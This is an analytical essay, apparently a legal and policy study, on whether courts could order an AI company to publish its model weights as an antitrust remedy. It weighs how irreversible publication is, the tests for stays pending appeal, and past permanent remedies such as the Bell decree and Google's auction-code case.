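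On that reading, a provider could meet its duty by deleting its page and telling every business customer it knows of to stop using the model, even if this didn't achieve a recall. The Commission can also accept a provider's commitments and make them binding. This would be more useful before publication, when the provider can still promise to delay release.

American deletion orders have a similar weakness. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo app company it had accused of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial-recognition system had wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters, agreed to delete the images and any models built from them. It also had to tell outside companies that had received this material to delete it.

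If Everalbum had published its models, it could have fully obeyed the order to delete them while other people's copies kept working. The order would even have put the company at a disadvantage, since its rivals could have kept using the models.

### Known firms and unknown holders

Most large companies obey the law when someone points out that they are breaking it, and a court can seize their assets if they do not. A licence or a takedown is therefore still of some use after publication.

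| Who has the weights | What the developer or a court can still do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A model-sharing site | Have the pages removed and exact copies blocked | Earlier downloads and copies on other sites |
| A company selling a service that runs on the model | End the service, if the licence or a court order allows it | Customers' finished work and the staff's experience |
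| A company using the model internally | Demand deletion and, with a right of inspection, check for it | Use that nobody reports |
| An unknown person | Nothing until someone identifies them | A working copy and any copies made from it |

The top three rows depend on a legal ground for acting. Most takedown notices rely on copyright, but American copyright protects the work of human authors, and it is unclear whether it covers numbers produced by an automated training process. An antitrust judgment might not provide a ground either, because a website that hosts copies on its own initiative is not obviously acting with the company.

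A publication order would be harder to undo if it required a permissive licence like the one for VibeVoice. Anyone holding the weights would have permission to use them, and a later court would have to find a reason why that permission had ended. The first court could avoid this by requiring a licence that expires if a higher court reverses the order. Most established firms would then have to stop using the weights. But the remedy would lose some of the certainty that makes publication attractive to start-ups.

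Such a licence would be much less effective against people who do not care about being sued. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). *Beyond the Binary*, the paper that describes this case, concludes that technical access to the weights matters more than the legal restrictions on them.

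A court could also make everyone register before downloading, which would give it a list of the first recipients. It could then notify them if a danger emerged, and many would probably cooperate. But the list would become incomplete as soon as one of them shared the files, as happened with LLaMA.

### How permanent is publication in practice?

Takedowns can achieve more than the failed withdrawals suggest. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 1.5% of the model pages on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads. Removing a few popular pages would therefore cut off the route that most people use. Someone who has to find a working torrent and worry about whether it contains a virus may well give up.

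Websites do not all follow the same rules, however, and users move between them. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, announced a ban on models designed to imitate real people. Users saved thousands of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Websites also tend to act only when they have a reason to, and a permissive licence takes away the most common one. Microsoft removed VibeVoice from Hugging Face, but a mirror of it is on the same site. Takedowns can considerably reduce the number of people who later obtain a model, but not the number who already have it.

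The cost of hardware also keeps many people from using the largest models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it would fill about 1.4 terabytes, more than ten times the memory of the desktop computer Willison used. Outsiders such as 6block have published compressed copies, but few households could run them at a reasonable speed. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with more than 100 billion weights account for 1% of all-time downloads, while those with fewer than 1 billion account for 83%.

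This is a substantial limit if the court orders publication of a leading company's largest model. Most of those able to run it would be firms, universities, governments and customers of cloud companies, which rent out computers. A court or regulator could identify the cloud companies and try to make them refuse service to particular customers. But the cloud companies would have to know what those customers were running, and customers often have good reasons to keep that private. The limit also would not stop wealthy or state-backed attackers, who can buy the machines.

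Hardware costs are a weaker barrier for smaller models, and the barrier weakens over time. Willison ran his 125-billion-weight model on a machine that went on sale for about $4,000 in 2025. The model was heavily compressed, which usually makes answers worse, and his test, drawing a pelican on a bicycle, gives little idea of how it would handle harder work. But a person can store a large model today and run it when the equipment gets cheaper, so high costs may delay some uses without preventing them.

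The strongest objection is that models quickly become outdated. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in September 2026, according to estimates in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Hugging Face's November report put the gap at two to five months on the tests it considered. If a court published a leading closed model today, other developers would probably offer something similar for free within six months, and most users would switch to newer models. If an appeals court reversed the order two years later, the published weights would have little commercial value.

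Old models do not vanish, though. The AI Wire reports that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded on Hugging Face by August. Many popular downloads are small models for narrow tasks, so this is only weak evidence about how long people keep using a general-purpose chatbot. The models that developers build on are a more telling sign. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese models. Parts of a published model can survive in its successors after people have stopped using the original.

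Ageing also affects safety differently from competition. A model that can help someone break into a computer can still do so after a better model appears. It becomes less dangerous if owners of vulnerable computers fix them, and it adds less to the overall danger if similar help is available elsewhere. Both may happen within months, but neither is certain, and some organisations leave old software unpatched for years.

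The weights a company is forced to publish are most valuable to rivals in the first few months, before comparable free models appear. An appeal can easily take longer than that, and by the time the weights are worthless, the company has already lost the lead it was trying to protect.

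## Compelled disclosure while an appeal is pending

In the United States and the European Union, a firm that appeals an antitrust order must comply with it while the appeal is pending, unless a judge suspends the order. This is tolerable for many duties, because a firm that wins its appeal can return to its old contracts. But a firm that had to publish its weights in the meantime would win only the right to stop publishing them. Its request to suspend the order could therefore matter more to it than the appeal.

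### The American test for a stay

A firm that wants a stay pending appeal normally asks the trial judge first, then the appeals court and finally the Supreme Court. The test comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), an immigration case. The firm must show that it is likely to win the appeal and will suffer irreparable harm without a stay. The court also considers whether a stay would substantially harm other parties, and what the public interest requires. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, set out this test in a brief in the Google search case.

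In *Nken* the Supreme Court called the first two factors the most critical and said the other two merge when the government is the opposing party, since the government represents the public. Even a firm that proves irreparable harm has no right to a stay, because the judge has discretion to deny one.

The first factor is awkward for the trial judge, because the firm is asking the judge to predict that a higher court will find the judge wrong. Some courts accept a serious legal question instead of a probable win if the harm is grave enough. The firm can also focus on the remedy, since it may have a good argument that the order goes too far even if it has little hope of overturning the finding that it broke the law.

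Irreparable harm is usually harder to prove. The federal appeals court in Washington, which will decide Google's appeal, requires the harm to be certain, great and imminent. Lost money does not normally count, because it can be repaid later. This reasoning is weaker in a government case than in an ordinary business dispute, because a firm generally cannot recover its losses from the government if the order it obeyed is overturned.

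Qualcomm, which makes chips for mobile phones, won one of the few stays of a compulsory licence in a recent American monopoly case. In May 2019 a federal judge in California ordered it to license its patents to competing chipmakers and to renegotiate contracts with phone makers. An appeals court suspended those duties in August, finding that Qualcomm had raised serious legal questions and could not easily undo a large number of new contracts. The same court overturned the whole judgment a year later, so without the stay Qualcomm would have spent that year signing licences that the law did not require.

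The US Supreme Court, however, refused to suspend part of an order requiring Google to open its Android app store to competitors, in a case brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. The Court's *Order List* (2025) records the refusal in one sentence, without reasons. An appeals court had already upheld the order, which probably made a stay harder to justify.

### Google's request in the search case

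On January 16, 2026, Google appealed in the search case and asked Judge Mehta for a partial stay. MLex's *Google seeks partial stay of judgment in US DOJ's search monopoly lawsuit* (2026) reports that Google wanted to suspend its duties to share data with qualified competitors and to supply them with live results and advertisements. Google did not ask to suspend the limits on its exclusive contracts.

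Google mainly argued that it could not take the data back. MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* describes a brief in which Google wrote that complying during the appeal would make it "irreversibly disclose and share valuable assets and user data". Google said it could never recover the value of the search results, advertisements and intellectual property it had to license. It complained that the plaintiffs had not explained how anyone could undo these consequences.

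Google also argued that disclosure would harm people outside the case. It said that handing over data about users' searches would put their privacy at risk. Independent analysts also warned that the sharing could put private information at risk in ways users had never agreed to (Michigan Public, 2025). Google said advertisers would be harmed too, because it would be less able to detect fraud on other companies' sites.

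The Justice Department and the states replied mainly that it was too early to judge the harms Google predicted. Those harms "are not imminent -- they are distant", they wrote in the filing quoted in MediaPost's *DOJ Fights Google's 'Premature' Request To Stay Antitrust Order*. The Technical Committee, the parties and the court still had to settle the terms before Google could hand over any data. Google answered that it had raised the issue early to spare the judge an emergency motion later.

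Public Knowledge went further and denied that the harm was irreparable. It argued that the data were not trade secrets, that the judgment contained enough safeguards, and that courts routinely make monopolists share proprietary information. The last point is true but does not answer Google's objection, because a court may be right to order the sharing and still be unable to reverse it if a higher court disagrees.

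Judge Mehta refused the stay on May 7, 2026. He wrote that nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference for the harms" because the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the identity of the recipients were all unsettled. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that he called the request premature and allowed Google to renew it. The Justice Department must give Google and the court 45 days' notice before any competitor can use the data or the live results, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026).

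Google lost its motion for a stay but kept most of the protection it had wanted. No competitor could receive anything without warning, and Google would have time to ask again once the terms were known. The plaintiffs had opposed a stay "only for now".

It is less clear whether the judge decided that disclosure alone can be irreparable harm. News Anarchist's *Antitrust Remedies Order Takes Effect as US Judge Denies Google's Stay Motion* (2026) quotes him as writing that there is "no rule in this circuit" under which any disclosure of information justifies a stay. The quotation may not be reliable, because the site produces its articles with AI assistance, this one wrongly states that Google must sell Chrome, and neither MediaPost nor MLex reports the sentence. But it would fit the rest of the order, since a judge who thought that any disclosure was enough would not have needed to know the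 licence terms or the recipients.

In *Faiveley v. Wabtec* (2009), a case about trade secrets for New York subway car brakes, the federal appeals court in New York held that a competitor's misuse of a trade secret does not automatically cause irreparable harm. If the competitor only uses the secret in its own products, money can usually make up the loss. But a court may presume irreparable harm if the competitor is likely to spread the secret to others, because a secret that everyone knows is worth nothing.

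The case involved theft rather than a court order, but the same distinction applies to court orders. Google's data would go to approved companies that may not pass it on without permission, so Google has to show how those particular companies would harm it. A company ordered to publish weights would not need to predict a leak, because complying would make the files available to everyone.

### The appeal and the unfinished licences

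The details that Judge Mehta found missing in May were still in dispute that autumn. In an order of May 29, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) listed several matters that depend on the Technical Committee's work, including how often Google must hand over user data, the cap on live results, the standard licences and the approval of competitors. Google may object to the committee's recommendations and put its case to the judge. In October the plaintiffs proposed a standard licence for live results and advertisements, and Google filed objections. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the enforcers wanted more than the judge had imagined. As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have renewed its request for a stay.

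The plaintiffs are also appealing, and filed their notices on February 3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). They want the appeals court to revisit Judge Mehta's refusal to ban Google's payments to companies such as Apple. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the court to hear arguments as early as December 9. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on October 21, still listed arguments as unscheduled. Even if the court hears the case in December, it will probably not decide before 2027.

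The appeal could therefore end before Google has shared much data. If it does, the time spent writing licences will have had roughly the effect Google wanted from a stay. A publication order would avoid this delay, since no recipients would need approval and the order could use an existing standard licence.

### IMS Health and Microsoft

A firm that challenges a European Commission decision can ask the president of the EU's General Court to suspend it. The firm must meet three conditions, and the request fails if any one of them is not met. The firm needs a prima facie case, meaning legal arguments serious enough that the court cannot dismiss them at first sight. The matter must be urgent, meaning that without a suspension the firm itself would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The firm's interest in a suspension must also outweigh the interests of competitors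 and the public in having the decision take effect at once.

The first condition is easier to meet than the American requirement that the appeal be likely to succeed, so the parties argue mostly about urgency. As in the United States, financial loss is usually not enough. The exceptions are a loss that would threaten the firm's survival and a loss that nobody could measure.

Bo Vesterdorf, then president of the Court of First Instance (now the General Court), decided two well-known requests for suspension. He suspended a compulsory licence in 2001 and refused to suspend a disclosure order in 2004.

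IMS Health sold drug companies reports on medicine sales in Germany, using a map that divided the country into 1,860 small areas. Customers had built their own systems around this map, and competitors said they could not sell reports based on any other. German courts had stopped one competitor, NDC Health, from using it because of IMS's copyright. In July 2001 the European Commission ordered IMS to license the map to competitors for a fee while the Commission finished its investigation.

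Vesterdorf suspended the order provisionally in August and then, on October 26, until the court could decide the case. He saw a serious legal dispute because, in the leading earlier case, the owners of television listings had used copyright to block a new kind of product, a weekly guide to all channels, whereas NDC wanted to sell the same kind of report as IMS. The licence would also take away the core of IMS's copyright and could change the market in ways that would be very hard to reverse. On the third condition, he thought the Commission had given too much weight to the interests of particular competitors, when the law's main purpose is to protect competition and consumers.

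In March 2004, the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to give makers of server software the information they needed to work properly with Windows. The disclosure requirement was the European counterpart of the American licensing duty that Microsoft took years to carry out. Microsoft argued, much as Google would in 2026, that even if it won its appeal, competitors would still know its secrets.

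On December 22, 2004, Vesterdorf accepted that Microsoft had serious legal arguments but refused the suspension because the company had not proved urgency. He reasoned that disclosing a secret does not always cause serious harm, and that Microsoft had not provided evidence that it would here. The information described how computers exchange messages and did not include Microsoft's source code, so competitors would still have to write their own software. They would receive the information under licence, and Microsoft was already licensing related information in the United States.

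The results in IMS and Microsoft seem to differ for two reasons. The IMS decision was itself a temporary measure, which the Commission took before it had finished investigating and on a disputed reading of the law, while the Microsoft decision followed an investigation of more than five years. IMS could also point to a specific loss in its main German business, where competitors would sell nearly the same product, while Microsoft's predictions were more general. Secrecy does not explain the different results, because IMS's competitors already knew the map and Microsoft's information was largely confidential.

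An order to publish weights looks more like *IMS Health* on both points. The first such order would have no clear precedent, and any such order would give competitors a finished product that they could sell almost immediately. A full investigation before the order would count in the authority's favour, as it did in *Microsoft*.

Later events were consistent with both rulings. The Commission withdrew the IMS order in August 2003, after a German appeals court had given competitors more room to develop their own maps, so IMS never had to grant the licence. Microsoft lost its main case in September 2007. But Microsoft was slow to disclose even though Vesterdorf had refused to suspend the order. The Commission fined it another €280.5 million in 2006 for incomplete documents and did not consider it compliant until October 2007, almost three years after his ruling.

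A third case involved disclosure to the public. The Commission had fined the glass maker Pilkington for its part in a car-glass cartel, and planned to publish a version of its decision that included customer names and pricing details, which Pilkington said were business secrets. The General Court's president suspended publication of those details until the court ruled, and in September 2013 the vice-president of the EU's highest court upheld the suspension. The harm would depend on who read the details and what they did with them, so nobody could calculate it afterwards. A company ordered to publish weights could make the same argument, since it would not know who had downloaded the files.

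### Google's European appeals

The same kind of dispute has arisen in Europe under the Digital Markets Act. In September 2026 Google appealed to the General Court against two Commission decisions. One requires it to share search data with competitors by January 2027, and the other requires changes to Android by July 2027. Google said the first would make it share people's search history "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

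Google does not appear to have asked for either decision to be suspended. Schwartz mentions only the appeals, which leave the deadlines in force, and adds that Google has opened a programme for companies to apply for the data. If Google misses the deadlines, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. A judgment by January is very unlikely, so without a suspension Google will probably have to share the first data while the appeal is pending.

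The one prominent earlier request to suspend a decision under the Digital Markets Act failed. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, asked the president of the General Court to suspend its designation as a gatekeeper, partly because it feared having to reveal how it profiles users. He refused in February 2024, finding that ByteDance had not shown a real risk of serious and irreparable harm. Google, unlike ByteDance, could point to a set date for its disclosure.

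### How the tests would apply to weights

Suppose a court orders an AI company to publish its leading model within 30 days, and the company appeals. Its chances depend on the case, but it could challenge the remedy even if the evidence of wrongdoing were strong. It could argue that hosted access would have restored competition with less damage, or that its model owed more to its engineers than to its illegal contracts. It would be far from certain to win, because American appeals courts give trial judges a lot of freedom over remedies. But because the order is novel, the appeal would probably still raise a serious question. That was enough to meet the merits part of the test for a stay in Qualcomm's case, and it would be enough in Europe.

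Judge Mehta's reason for refusing Google's stay would soon stop applying to an order to publish model weights, because everyone would know what the company had to release, to whom and when. The company would also have to show that it had a great deal to lose. If it had already announced that it would publish the same model next spring, it would lose only a few months of exclusive use. If similar open-weight models were already free to download, the loss might be small.

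A company with a leading closed model could probably prove serious harm. Competitors could offer the model the day after its release without having paid to train it, and customers would have little reason to keep paying the company's prices. If an appeals court later overturned the order, the company could not recover its losses from anyone, because the government generally would not be liable and people who downloaded the files while the order was in force would have done nothing wrong.

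To get a stay in either the United States or Europe, a company must prove that it would itself suffer irreparable harm, so showing that the model is dangerous to others is not enough. Judges consider that danger afterwards, as part of the public interest in the United States and the balance of interests in Europe. A company with a weak claim of commercial harm could therefore lose even if its safety argument was good, although a worried judge would have other ways to postpone the release.

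The two most important dangers would be the exposure of personal information and criminal use. A model can sometimes reproduce personal information from its training data, and anyone with the weights could try to extract it without the developer noticing. Others might strip out the model's safeguards and use it for crime. The judge should count only the risk that release would add beyond that of models already available, and the company should have to produce test results comparing its model with those. A general warning about AI would resemble the predictions that failed in *Microsoft*, and the company has an obvious interest in describing its product as dangerous at that moment.

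### The harm that delay causes

A stay can also cause harm. Public Knowledge's *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies* warned that the appeal could take two or three years, during which Google might gain the same hold over AI that it had over search. It noted that Google had already arranged for Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to offer its Gemini assistant. Days before appealing, Google also announced a deal to supply the AI behind Apple's Siri, for which Apple will pay about $1 billion a year.

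The warning is plausible, but these deals are weak evidence against the stay Google requested. Google had not asked to suspend the ban on exclusive contracts, which covers the Gemini app, so that ban would have remained in force even if the court had granted the stay. The stronger argument is that a small search engine cannot improve its results with data it has not received, and it may run out of money before the appeal ends.

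Delaying disclosure during an appeal can cause harm as permanent as disclosure itself. A start-up that closes during the appeal does not reopen if the court upholds the order, and customers who have settled on one supplier may not want to switch. American law lets businesses sue for three times the losses an antitrust violation caused them, which helps those who can prove a loss but does little for people who would have used a product that was never built. Competitors also find it harder than the firm to produce evidence of harm, because they have to describe a market that does not yet exist, while the firm can describe the secret it is about to lose.

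Delay would especially weaken an order to publish an AI model's weights, because models age quickly. After a two-year stay, competitors would receive an outdated model even if the court upheld the order. The court could limit this harm by hearing the appeal quickly, or by requiring the company to publish whatever model it is selling when the appeal ends. It has no similar way to limit the harm if the company publishes the weights and then wins its appeal.

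For that reason, a company with a reasonably strong appeal would probably get a stay, at least for a leading closed model with no close open-weight equivalent. The company would then have strong reason to prolong the appeal. A judge could more safely leave an order for hosted access in force during the appeal, so hosted access could reach competitors sooner than published weights, even though publication looks like the fastest remedy.

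## Permanent remedies in past cases and the argument for them

American courts have ordered remedies that later judges could not easily undo. They have broken up companies, taken away patent rights and approved settlements that required firms to license inventions for free. Supporters of such remedies see permanence as an advantage, because a monopolist that has permanently lost an asset cannot use it to shut out rivals again.

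### Forced sales

In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies. In 1961 it ordered the chemical maker du Pont to sell its 23% stake in General Motors, and called a forced sale "simple, relatively easy to administer, and sure". The alternative was a list of prohibitions that the government and the courts would have had to police for years.

Even after a forced sale is ordered, a court can stop it before the buyer takes over, as JELD-WEN asked one to do. In June 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two but suspended the order during the appeal. The appeals court overturned the order a year later, so the split never happened.

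Later mergers can reverse even a completed break-up. In 1984 AT&T, which had run most of the American telephone system, handed its local networks to seven regional companies under a settlement with the government. One of the seven, SBC, bought two of the others in the 1990s, AT&T itself in 2005 and another regional company in 2006. SBC could do this because each business still had an owner who could sell it. A company that had published its weights could not buy back exclusive control, because it would have to find and pay everyone with a copy.

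The AT&T break-up may still have been worthwhile. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025), filed in the Google advertising case, cites research by economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, who found that the break-up significantly increased American innovation in telecommunications.

### Hartford-Empire and General Electric

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing how the invention works. In the mid-twentieth century, American patents lasted 17 years from the day the government granted them.

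In *Hartford-Empire* (1945), a group of companies had pooled more than 600 patents on glassmaking machinery and used them to decide who could make which bottles and jars. Machines licensed under the pool produced about 94% of the country's machine-made glass containers. The trial judge ordered the companies to license their existing patents to everyone for free.

The Supreme Court struck out the free licences. Justice Owen Roberts wrote that a court could make the companies license their patents at reasonable royalties, but that valid patents were property, and taking them without payment would go beyond ending the violation. Two justices dissented. In a 1947 case about paint pigments, the Court avoided deciding whether a judge could ever order free licences.

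In 1953, Phillip Forman, a federal judge in New Jersey, ordered General Electric to dedicate its existing patents on light bulbs and their parts to the public, so that anyone could use the inventions without asking. The company had used its patents to control the light bulb market. Forman reasoned that a small manufacturer could not afford to fight a huge collection of patents one lawsuit at a time, and that even a modest royalty might wipe out its profit on a cheap product. But he refused to break up General Electric's bulb business.

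The two decisions leave it uncertain whether a court can impose free licences on a firm that objects. Many later free licences came from settlements, where the firm had agreed to them and no court had to decide the question. An AI company ordered to publish its weights would surely cite *Hartford-Empire*, since its model is also valuable property. The government could answer that illegal conduct had helped pay for the model, as Forman reasoned about General Electric's patents. But it could not easily propose reasonable royalties instead, because they are hard to collect from people who download a file anonymously.

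### The Bell decree

The most studied free licence came from a settlement with AT&T, then often called the Bell System. In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its equipment maker, because the two shut other manufacturers out of the telephone equipment market. A decree ended the case in January 1956 and left the companies together. AT&T had to stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications and license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to nearly anyone who applied. It could charge reasonable royalties for later patents.

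Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Schnitzer studied the decree's effects in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). They counted how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's, since a citation suggests that an inventor built on the earlier work. They compared Bell's patents with others from the same year and field that had been cited equally often before the 1949 suit. If citations to the two groups moved together until the decree and then diverged, the free licences were a likely cause.

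A 2017 version of the study estimated a 17% increase in citations over the first five years, or about 1,000 extra citations. Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, older companies.

Watzinger and colleagues found the increase only outside telecommunications, the industry the government had sued over. Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a rival with free patents had almost nobody to sell to. The researchers concluded that compulsory licensing works only if the dominant firm cannot keep rivals out of the market for the product.

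Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation. The decree gave companies outside telecommunications both free licences to Bell's patents and an assurance that Bell would not compete with them, so the licences alone might have achieved less.

The Department of Justice went further, telling the court in the Google case that the decree "led ultimately" to the technology industry and start-ups of Silicon Valley. This probably overstates the decree's effect, because Bell had been licensing the transistor for a fee since 1952 and Texas Instruments was selling transistors before the decree.

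### Why weights are different from patents

Bell had published its inventions in its patents before the decree, so a free licence gave companies permission to use what they could already read about. Bell also had to supply technical information to licensees for a fee, which was a true disclosure, but the patents were the main part of the bargain.

Publishing weights reveals a secret and gives people a working product at the same time. If a court ended a patent licence, the owner could look for factories and shops still using the invention and sue them, but copies of published weights would keep working even after a court ended permission to use them.

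Unlike model weights, patents also expire. The last patent that Bell had to license for free expired in January 1973, nine years before a new settlement replaced the decree. Even if the free licences had been a mistake, they could have cost Bell at most 17 years of royalties on any patent.

| Remedy | What others receive | What could restore the firm's position | Natural end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sale | One buyer gets the asset | Cancelling the sale in time, or buying the asset back | None |
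| Patent dedicated to the public | Everyone may use a published invention | Very little | The date the patent would have expired |
| Royalty-free patent licence | Licensees may use a published invention | Ending the licence and suing those who continue | The patent's expiry |
| Published weights | Anyone may copy a working product that was secret | Very little, because copies still work without permission | None, though the model becomes outdated |

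### The request to open Google's auction code

The closest modern request combined secret material with a permanent licence. The government and 17 states wanted Google to publish the code that picks the winning advertisement and its price in DFP, a Google program that many websites use to manage their advertising space. They called this code the "final auction logic". When someone opens a page, DFP compares the advertisements that the website has sold directly with bids from exchanges, including Google's AdX.

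The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) would give Google 30 days to identify the code and the plaintiffs 180 days to choose an independent organisation to look after the public version. Google would then have two years to publish working code that closely reproduced the auction as it stood when the judgment took effect. It would have to switch off its private version 30 days after publication, and each website could choose which version of the public code to use.

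Google would publish the code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that the proposal described as perpetual and irrevocable. Anyone could copy, change or sell the code. The judgment would last fifteen years, with close supervision for the first ten, so the licence would last longer than the court's control over Google.

The Department of Justice argued that free code would make it cheaper to build a competitor to DFP and would let websites check whether the auction favoured AdX. Google had also improved the code with data from its illegally gained scale, so publishing it would share that gain with the rivals who had lost out. Above all, the department wanted customers and competitors to believe the change would last. A witness from the *Daily Mail* said that without structural relief he could not be sure the effects would last, and that this doubt would make it harder for his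 business to leave DFP.

Google (2025) replied that compulsory open-sourcing was a "de facto divestiture" and needed the same heavy justification as a forced sale. It relied on a 2004 appeals court ruling that upheld a refusal to make Microsoft disclose and license its browser's source code. Google also argued that the judge had never found secrecy about the auction code to have harmed competition. Instead, it offered to give websites data and documents explaining DFP's choices, and to let them run the last auction through Prebid, an open-source system that many websites already use to collect bids.

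The two sides disagreed about whether the plan would work. The department cited Google's internal estimate that a similar project would take four years at most, and the president of Prebid, the likely administrator, thought six months might be enough. Google answered that its engineers had studied a much narrower project. It said moving the code outside DFP could add 15 to 45 minutes of data processing to a single request, in a system that handles about 8 million requests a second. Small websites might have to pay someone to run the auction for them. Prebid had fewer than ten full-time engineers.

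In arguing against the proposal, Google did not object separately to the irrevocable licence. It came closest when it warned that the court would have no control over maintenance, security or decisions about the code if the administrator turned out to be incompetent or dishonest.

Judge Brinkema rejected the request on September 2, 2026, along with the sale of AdX and a possible later sale of the rest of DFP. Her 106-page opinion became public two weeks later. Montoya reports that complexity was one of several reasons she refused a break-up. She agreed with Google that courts do not order sales to remedy tying, which means making customers who want one product take another as well. She was concerned that the plaintiffs had no committed buyer, and that AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway. She also held that structural remedies are not meant to provide "certainty" that a monopolist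 will have no incentive to break the law again.

Neither the Justice Department's statement nor the press reports give a separate reason for refusing to open the code, so the rejection is little evidence of how a judge would treat a permanent licence in a case without a forced sale. Arielle Garcia of the advertising watchdog Check My Ads thought the government had made its own task harder by introducing final auction logic, according to AdExchanger's *How Google Stands in the DOJ's Ad Tech Antitrust Suit*. The wider climate was also unfavourable, as the federal antitrust agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

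The plaintiffs did win behavioural duties that bind Google for six years. Google must connect both AdX and DFP to Prebid, send AdX's live bids to competing ad servers, share data and stop favouring its own products in certain ways. The Department of Justice (2026) called this a significant victory and stressed that Google had agreed under pressure to disclose how its auctions work. Websites should get some of the transparency they wanted, but the duties that provide it expire after six years.

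### The case for permanence

The plaintiffs' argument was more about monopolists than about advertising, and most of it can be applied to AI models. The argument assumes that a permanent remedy avoids years of supervision, stops the firm from degrading access, survives a change of government and gives entrants enough certainty to invest.

The advertising case shows why supervision is a burden. In October 2026 the two sides gave Judge Brinkema a 41-page draft judgment with their competing versions of many clauses side by side. Rijo (2026) reported in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* that the government wanted AdX open to rivals within six months, while Google wanted twelve. The two sides also disagreed about which countries to cover first, who owned certain data rights and what the court's monitor could do. These disputes arose before any of the duties had begun. This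 is roughly the position the Supreme Court had in mind when it warned judges not to become "central planners" of an industry.

But the open-source proposal would hardly have freed the judge from this work. The plaintiffs wanted ten years of supervision, a monitor and an outside administrator, because Google would still have run the rest of DFP and somebody would have had to check that it sent bids to the public auction fairly. A published AI model needs much less supervision, since it can run without the company. The main task would be finished once an expert had compared the published model's answers with those of the model the company sells. The judge would have more to supervise if the order also covered later models, because the judge would have to decide which ones counted and whether the company was moving improvements into other software to keep them private.

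The premise about degraded access is stronger. A company that has to serve its rivals usually has a reason to serve them badly. The Department of Justice quoted three people who had helped monitor earlier antitrust orders and who said a company's natural incentive is to do "the least amount possible" that still looks like compliance. The department also cited AdX Direct, a version of Google's exchange for websites that did not use DFP. According to the department, Google kept the product going as a "concept for antitrust" purposes while knowing it was inferior to the normal connection.

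This premise carries over best to AI. A provider of hosted access could likewise slow down a rival's requests, raise the price or hold back the best version of the model. It could do none of this once the rival has the weights. The provider could still publish weights without the software or instructions needed to run them well, but a court could require those too.

Governments also change their minds about antitrust cases. The Truman administration sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, and the Eisenhower administration settled without separating them. In September 2001, after an appeals court had overturned the order to break up Microsoft, the Justice Department under George W. Bush announced that it would no longer seek a break-up. A company under a long behavioural order can wait for friendlier officials to relax it, but no official could restore a company's exclusive control of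 published weights.

Officials in recent administrations have favoured open models for competition reasons. Besides the favourable comments by Gail Slater and the warier ones by Lina Khan, FTC staff wrote in 2024 that open-weight models could lower costs and give customers more choice. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) praised them because start-ups can use them "without being dependent on a closed model provider", but it left the decision to publish with the developer. Official support could fade after a serious incident, so the premise that later officials may change course applies to weights too. Whether permanence would then be an advantage depends on whether the original officials or their successors were right about openness.

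### Entrants who relied on access: American telephones

The argument about investment is harder to assess, because nobody can count the companies that would have entered a market under a different rule. American local telephone service offers a partial test. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the established local companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors at regulated prices. Regulators let entrants lease a complete set of these parts, so they could sell local calls without owning any wires or switches. By 2004 entrants were serving about 17 million lines this way.

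The established companies fought the rules in court for years. In March 2004 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down important parts of them, and in June the government decided not to ask the Supreme Court to restore them. AT&T, by then a long-distance company that leased local lines from its former subsidiaries, announced in July that it would stop seeking new household customers. In December the Federal Communications Commission voted to end the duty to lease switching for households and small businesses, after a transition that ran until March 2006.

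Most of the competition built on leased lines did not survive independently. SBC and Verizon, both descended from the old Bell companies, bought the two large entrants, AT&T and MCI respectively. Z-Tel, a smaller company that specialised in leased lines, renamed itself Trinsic and went bankrupt in 2007. Some entrants survived by negotiating new leases at higher prices. Cable television companies, which carried calls over their own wires, kept gaining telephone customers.

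This supports the claim that a business built on compulsory access can collapse when the law changes, but it is weaker evidence that entrants will not invest unless access is permanent. Entrants signed up millions of customers while the rules were under constant legal attack, though they spent heavily on marketing and comparatively little on their own equipment. Mobile phones and internet calling were also taking customers away, so some entrants might have failed even under the old rules.

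A start-up with published weights would be more like the cable companies, because it would control what its service ran on. It could sign a five-year contract with a hospital without worrying that a judge or a competitor would switch the model off. That certainty is valuable, although a fixed term with long notice might provide much of it.

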